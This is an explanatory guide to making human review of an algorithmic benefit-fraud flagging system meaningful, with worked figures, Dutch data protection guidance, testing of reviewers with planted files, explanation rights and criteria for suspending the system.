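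The fraud system in Rosa Keller's city flags 650 of 10,000 claims, and 490 of the flagged claims are honest. Suppose reviewers clear 60 per cent of the false flags and wrongly clear 10 per cent of the true ones.

| | Honest | Fraudulent | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 490 | 160 | 650 |
| Cleared by reviewers | 294 | 16 | 310 |
| Penalised | 196 | 144 | 340 |

Review spares 294 honest people, but 58 per cent of those the city penalises are still honest. Reviewers would have to clear 97 per cent of the false flags to reduce that share to one in ten while catching the same 144 fraudsters. A second reviewer would not achieve this. If the second reviewer did as well as the first on the remaining 340 cases, the city would still penalise 78 honest people and 130 fraudsters. This estimate is optimistic, because the first reviewer would already have cleared the easy cases.

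Better instructions might help more. A reviewer who needs a reason to reject a flag will tend to confirm it whenever the file is unclear. The city should tell her to clear the claim unless she finds evidence of fraud, and not to treat the flag as evidence. Some of the 144 fraudsters would then be cleared because their files contain no proof, but the city should accept this before it accuses anyone of fraud.

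### How to recognise a rubber stamp

Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, calls a system "quasi-automated" if a person only rubber-stamps its results. He proposes seven criteria for identifying such systems. Review is more likely to be a formality if the reviewer has little time, few qualifications, heavy personal liability, little support or incomplete information. The same is true if she has to adapt to the software because it wasn't adapted to her, or if she hardly ever changes a result. One of his examples is border control, where an EU guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate.

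Wagner drew on three case studies and set no cut-offs, so an agency can't prove that its review is real by going through his list. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has turned similar concerns into practical questions for people who design reviews. It consulted on them in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) and announced a final version that July in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

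### From flag to decision

Keller's city could organise its review as follows.

1. The flag opens a check, and the rent payments continue.
2. A caseworker reads the form, the payslips and any letter from the claimant, with the score hidden.
3. She records a provisional view and her reason for it.
4. The screen then shows which entries led to the flag, and she compares them with the original documents.
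5. If an innocent explanation is still possible, she asks the claimant.
6. She makes the decision and writes the reason in her own words.
7. The city tells the claimant the result, the reason and how to appeal.

The first step protects Keller's rent money and makes the system easier to justify legally. A government answer to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the Dutch lower house, summarises the authority's advice on automated selection by the tax, benefits and customs offices. Under that advice, the offices need no specific law if, among other conditions, the selection only helps them judge whether to ask questions or gather information, and a person properly handles the case before there are any consequences.

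The caseworker should be able to decide the claim without the software, and she also needs to know roughly how the software works and how often it is wrong. One person may not have both kinds of expertise, so the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests a team in which a caseworker who knows housing benefit works with a colleague who understands the model. The city could also tell reviewers, at no cost, that three in four flagged claimants are honest.

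The caseworker also needs more information than the model had. The authority gives the example of an empty address field, which software might treat as suspicious although the person's address is protected for her safety. A caseworker can recognise this only if she can look beyond the form, and can act on it only if the screen lets her correct an entry as well as press "confirm" or "clear". Asking for more information can also do harm, so she should ask Keller about the wages before asking the employer, who would otherwise learn that the city suspects Keller.

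The order of the information matters because of anchoring, the tendency to judge everything against what one saw first. A caseworker who first sees a red 0.71 may read an ordinary gap in the payslips as a sign of guilt. The authority suggests having reviewers make some decisions before they see the software's output, to test whether they have room for their own judgement. Keller's city has good reason to do this in every fraud case, because a caseworker can establish fraud from the documents without knowing the score. For a medical forecast, where the score might be more accurate than the doctor, the same routine could make doctors stick to a worse first guess.

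Even with the score hidden, however, the caseworker knows that the software flagged the file, because that is why it reached her. The authority suggests mixing in randomly chosen unflagged cases. If the city added 150 of these, reviewers could no longer assume that every file was suspicious. Reading them would take 75 hours and would probably uncover one fraud at most, so the sample is too small to measure how many frauds the software misses.

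### Time and workload

At 30 minutes each, the 650 reviews take 325 hours, or about nine weeks of one caseworker's time. The 30 minutes cover only the reading and a short phone call. If one case in five needs another hour, perhaps because a claimant has to find old payslips, the total rises to 455 hours.

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens sets no standard review time, because the time needed depends on the decision, but it warns against daily targets. The city can find a realistic figure by watching several caseworkers handle old files before it launches the system. Managers should also estimate the harm that faster reviews would cause. Suppose cutting the time to 15 minutes lowered the share of false flags that caseworkers clear from 60 to 40 per cent. The city would save 162 hours but penalise 98 more honest people, about one for every 100 minutes saved.

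### Authority without fear

Reviewers who have the formal power to overrule software may still be afraid to do so. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives the example of Poland's employment offices, which introduced a program for profiling jobseekers. According to the staff handbook, the system recorded every change. One adviser recalled a trainer warning staff not to correct profiles, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely overruled the program.

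If reviewers have to justify only rejecting a flag, they will prefer to confirm it. The city can remove this incentive by requiring a written reason for either decision. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends that people using AI for serious decisions justify them in their own words. A caseworker who confirms a flag would have to write, for example, that the claimant's bank statements show wages from a second employer she denied having. "High risk score" would not be an acceptable reason.

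Reviewers also need protection when they make an honest mistake. Wagner points to European aviation rules, which aim for a "just culture". Pilots and other front-line staff are not punished for decisions that fit their training and experience, but gross negligence and deliberate violations are not tolerated. A similar policy would protect a caseworker who cleared a fraudulent claim after checking the payslips, but not one who confirmed 40 flags without opening a file.

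### What to record

For each case, the city should log:

- the version of the model and the data it used;
- the reviewer's name and the documents she opened;
- her provisional view, her final decision and the reason for each;
- any contact with the claimant;
- when she started and finished, and when the decision took effect.

Without such records, an agency may be unable to defend even careful work. In November 2026 the Dutch authority found that the country's tax office failed ten of the twelve privacy requirements checked, according to Metro's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026). Employees may have checked some cases thoroughly, but the office could not demonstrate that human intervention in its algorithmic decisions was meaningful. It expects to need several more years to put its data protection in order everywhere.

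Times in a log need careful interpretation. A file logged as open for 30 minutes may have been left open over lunch, but four seconds is too short to read a payslip. The log will also contain sensitive details about claimants, so the city must limit who can read it. Another failing at the Dutch tax office was that some of its systems gave too many employees access to personal data.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

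The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends "mystery shopping", in which an organisation gives reviewers misleading data or wrong outputs and checks whether they notice. This shows how reviewers work under normal pressure, which a scheduled test does not.

To test its reviewers, Keller's city could copy 150 old files for which experienced staff have established the right answer, change the names and add them to the ordinary queue over a year. The flag would be false in 100 of them and true in 50. Without the true flags, a reviewer who cleared every file would get a perfect score. The false flags should resemble the model's real mistakes, such as counting wages that were paid late or income that belongs to someone else. Every reviewer will notice a misplaced comma in a salary, so including such errors would reveal little about how they handle harder cases.

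When the city uses planted files, it must make sure that no test decision reaches a real claimant. A fictional claimant also can't answer the phone, so either a colleague has to play the claimant or the city has to count the attempt to call as the correct response.

If reviewers clear 60 of the 100 false flags and 5 of the 50 true ones, the review is working about as well as the city assumed. If they clear 30 and 15, they are clearing 30 per cent of each, and the files are making no difference to their decisions. The results are more reliable for the office as a whole than for any one caseworker, because someone who normally clears 60 per cent of false flags would clear four or fewer out of ten about one time in six by chance. The authority also warns that monitoring can discourage staff from questioning the software, so the city should tell them about the tests and use the results mainly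 to improve training and workloads.

The override rate is a poor substitute for such a test, because it also depends on how good the model is. In the original example, reviewers override 310 of 650 flags, or 48 per cent. Suppose a better model produces only 100 false flags and the same 160 true ones. The same reviewers, working with the same accuracy, would now override 76 of 260, or 29 per cent. A manager who saw only the two rates might conclude that the reviewers had become less careful.

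Wagner's last criterion, that reviewers should change results regularly, has the same difficulty, because good reviewers will seldom disagree with software that is nearly always right. The authority more sensibly treats the override rate as a starting point for investigation. A rate close to zero is a reason to plant some errors and see whether reviewers catch them, which will show whether the software is good or the reviewers have stopped checking it.

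### What the claimant must be told

Keller can help correct a mistake only if she knows what it might be. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice set out what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result.

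Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result may be enough to meet this standard. A complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation does not meet it. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

A letter that gave Keller only her score of 0.71 would therefore be inadequate. The city could write: "The software flagged your claim because our records show no wages in April and May and €4,500 in June. It would not have done so if the records had shown €1,500 in each month." She would then know that her late pay was the cause and which payslip to send.

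In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance on explaining automated decisions. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), the guidance requires two kinds of explanation. A general explanation, usually given before the decision, covers the types of data used and how much weight each factor carries. A specific explanation, given on request, covers the person's own data, the weights and intermediate scores in their case, and how these led to the outcome. The authority recommends starting with a short overview of the decision, its consequences, the person's rights and the most important data, with further details for anyone who wants them.

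An organisation has a month to answer a request for an explanation and can take two more months if the case is complex, according to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026). This is too slow for a tenant whose rent is due next week, so the city should include the specific explanation in its first letter. An organisation that fears people will game the system may leave something out, but it must still give an explanation and tell the person that it is limited, and why.

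A specific explanation can also reveal discrimination. PPC Land describes a Finnish man who asked why software had refused him a loan and learned that he would have received it if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. A general statement that the lender considered "personal and financial factors" would have hidden this.

Adding a human reviewer can weaken a claimant's right to an explanation. Dutch appeal judges have held that the GDPR's specific right to an explanation applies only to solely automated decisions, so a company's decisions may fall outside it if their human review is genuine. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act will fill part of this gap. It covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems, even if a person makes the decision. If the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental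 rights, she can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide one. It also covers only high-risk systems, so its practical value is uncertain until the main duties for those systems begin in December 2027. An agency whose decision letters already give specific reasons will have little to change.

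### Why a language model cannot explain itself

The Dutch draft poses a serious problem for agencies that want language models to make decisions. It places models on a scale from easily understood, such as a short list of rules, to opaque, such as large neural networks. The authority believes no current technique produces an adequate explanation for opaque models. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) concludes that organisations using such models for automated decisions are unlikely to meet their duty to explain.

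Asking the model for its reasons does not solve the problem. PPC Land reports the draft's example of a model that correctly gives 3 as the square root of 9. When asked why, the model replies that 3 times 3 is 9. This is true and justifies the answer, but it does not describe how the model produced it.

If the authority keeps this position, an agency could not lawfully let an opaque language model refuse benefits by itself. The model could still draft a ruling for an official who reads the file and supplies her own reasons. If she merely signs the draft, the decision remains solely automated and the agency owes an explanation it cannot give.

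A safer arrangement would use the language model only to find facts and leave the decision to a fixed rule. For example, the model could extract €4,500 from a payslip, and ordinary software could compare that figure with the income limit. Nobody could fully explain how the model read the payslip, but Keller could compare the figure it found with the original. The draft guidance may change. The authority planned to publish the final version later in 2026, according to CPDP's *The Right to an Explanation in Automated Decision Making*, a notice for a workshop held that May.

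### Review before the decision or on appeal

An agency that reviews decisions only on appeal avoids most of the review work, because few people appeal. In Dutch parking enforcement, for example, cars with cameras scan number plates and check whether the driver has paid, which leads to 3 to 5 million fines a year. The Dutch authority estimates that more than 10 per cent of the fines are wrong, according to Blik op Nieuws' *AP*. The cameras can't detect that a driver is unloading, for instance, and they miss disabled parking cards behind the windscreen. When people object, 40 to 62 per cent of objections succeed.

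Most people never object. A newspaper survey of 18 municipalities, reported by NL Times, found that drivers appealed against an average of 18 per cent of these fines and that about half of the appeals succeeded. Some drivers who won had broken the rules but had a good excuse, so a withdrawn fine does not always mean the system was wrong.

Suppose flagged claimants in Keller's city also appeal in 18 per cent of cases, every honest person who appeals wins, every fraudster loses, and each review takes 30 minutes.

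| Arrangement | Honest people penalised at first | Still penalised after appeals | Staff hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Appeal only | 490 | 402 | 59 |
| Review before the decision, no appeal | 196 | 196 | 325 |
| Review before the decision, then appeal | 196 | 161 | 356 |

Imperfect review before the decision spares 294 honest people, while a perfect appeal would rescue 88. People who stand to lose their rent money may appeal more often than drivers, but some will be ill, afraid or unaware that they can appeal. PPC Land reports a Dutch survey of 1,480 people in which nearly two in five did not know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions.

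Appeals also come too late for some people. Drivers often learn of a fine only days later, and may have repeated the mistake by then. Some municipalities demand payment while an objection is still open. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wants stronger human checks, preferably on the street, where an inspector can see the disabled parking card. According to its *Inzet van scanauto’s voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026), the enforcement process already includes human assessment, but this has not prevented these errors.

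Even with good review beforehand, the city needs appeals, because claimants bring facts that no caseworker thought to ask about. A different caseworker should hear the appeal, judge the case without deferring to the first reviewer, and have the power to reverse the decision. Claimants should be able to appeal by phone or in person, and the city should not impose the penalty until the appeal is over.

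Someone must also look for other people with the same problem. Suppose 12 of the 35 honest people who win their appeals were penalised because their wages arrived late. If the other 161 are similar, about 55 of them were penalised for the same reason. The city can search its records for them and reopen their cases. Without this step, a successful appeal helps only the person who brought it, as happened with Robodebt.

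### Signs of sham review

An organisation can run a sham review process without intending to. Metro's *Privacywaakhond waarschuwt* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority examined 29 debt collectors and found that some decisions were fully automatic and the firms often did not know which rules applied. The trade association said it supported human assessment of decisions with serious consequences but could not tell whether the findings were typical of its members.

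An inspector could look for the following signs.

| Sign | How to check |
|---|---|
| Reviewers see little except the score | Ask one to handle a case while you watch |
| They confirm cases faster than anyone could read them | Compare the log with timed reviews of similar files |
| Their reasons repeat the software's wording | Read 50 decisions in a row |
| Only overrides need a justification | Confirm one test case and clear another |
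| Reviewers don't know how to correct wrong data | Ask them to correct a wage entry |
| They clear true and false flags at the same rate | Plant files with known answers |
| The penalty starts before the review | Compare the two dates in the log |

Only the last of these signs is conclusive by itself. Two reviewers may use the same wording because they found the same problem, and a claimant's admission can make a case quick to confirm. But if a penalty regularly takes effect before anyone has looked at the file, there is no human in the loop, even if someone reads the file carefully afterwards.

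### When to suspend the system

The city should decide before launch what would make it stop using flags, because managers will find it harder to set a limit once they depend on the savings. Reasonable grounds include:

- reviewers clear true and false planted flags at about the same rate;
- the wait for a review has become longer than claimants can safely go without a decision;
- staff can't find out why the software flagged people;
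- several successful appeals have the same cause, and the city can't correct it immediately;
- wrong data have reached the model, and nobody knows which claims they affected.

Managers are tempted to shorten reviews when a backlog builds up. The city's 650 flags arrive at about 12 a week, and a caseworker with seven hours a week for reviews can handle 14. If a change in the form doubles the flags to 25 a week, the queue grows by 11 cases every week. The city can add staff or raise the threshold, but if it can do neither quickly enough, it should switch the flags off.

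A named official needs the power to switch off a faulty system without asking the people who bought the software. While the system is off, payments should continue, and caseworkers can investigate claims chosen at random or because of specific evidence. The city should also reopen past decisions that the fault may have affected.

Suspending the system would stop it and its reviewers from catching about 12 frauds a month, but they also penalise about 16 honest people a month. Before the city turns the flags back on, it should correct the fault and give the reviewers a new set of planted files.
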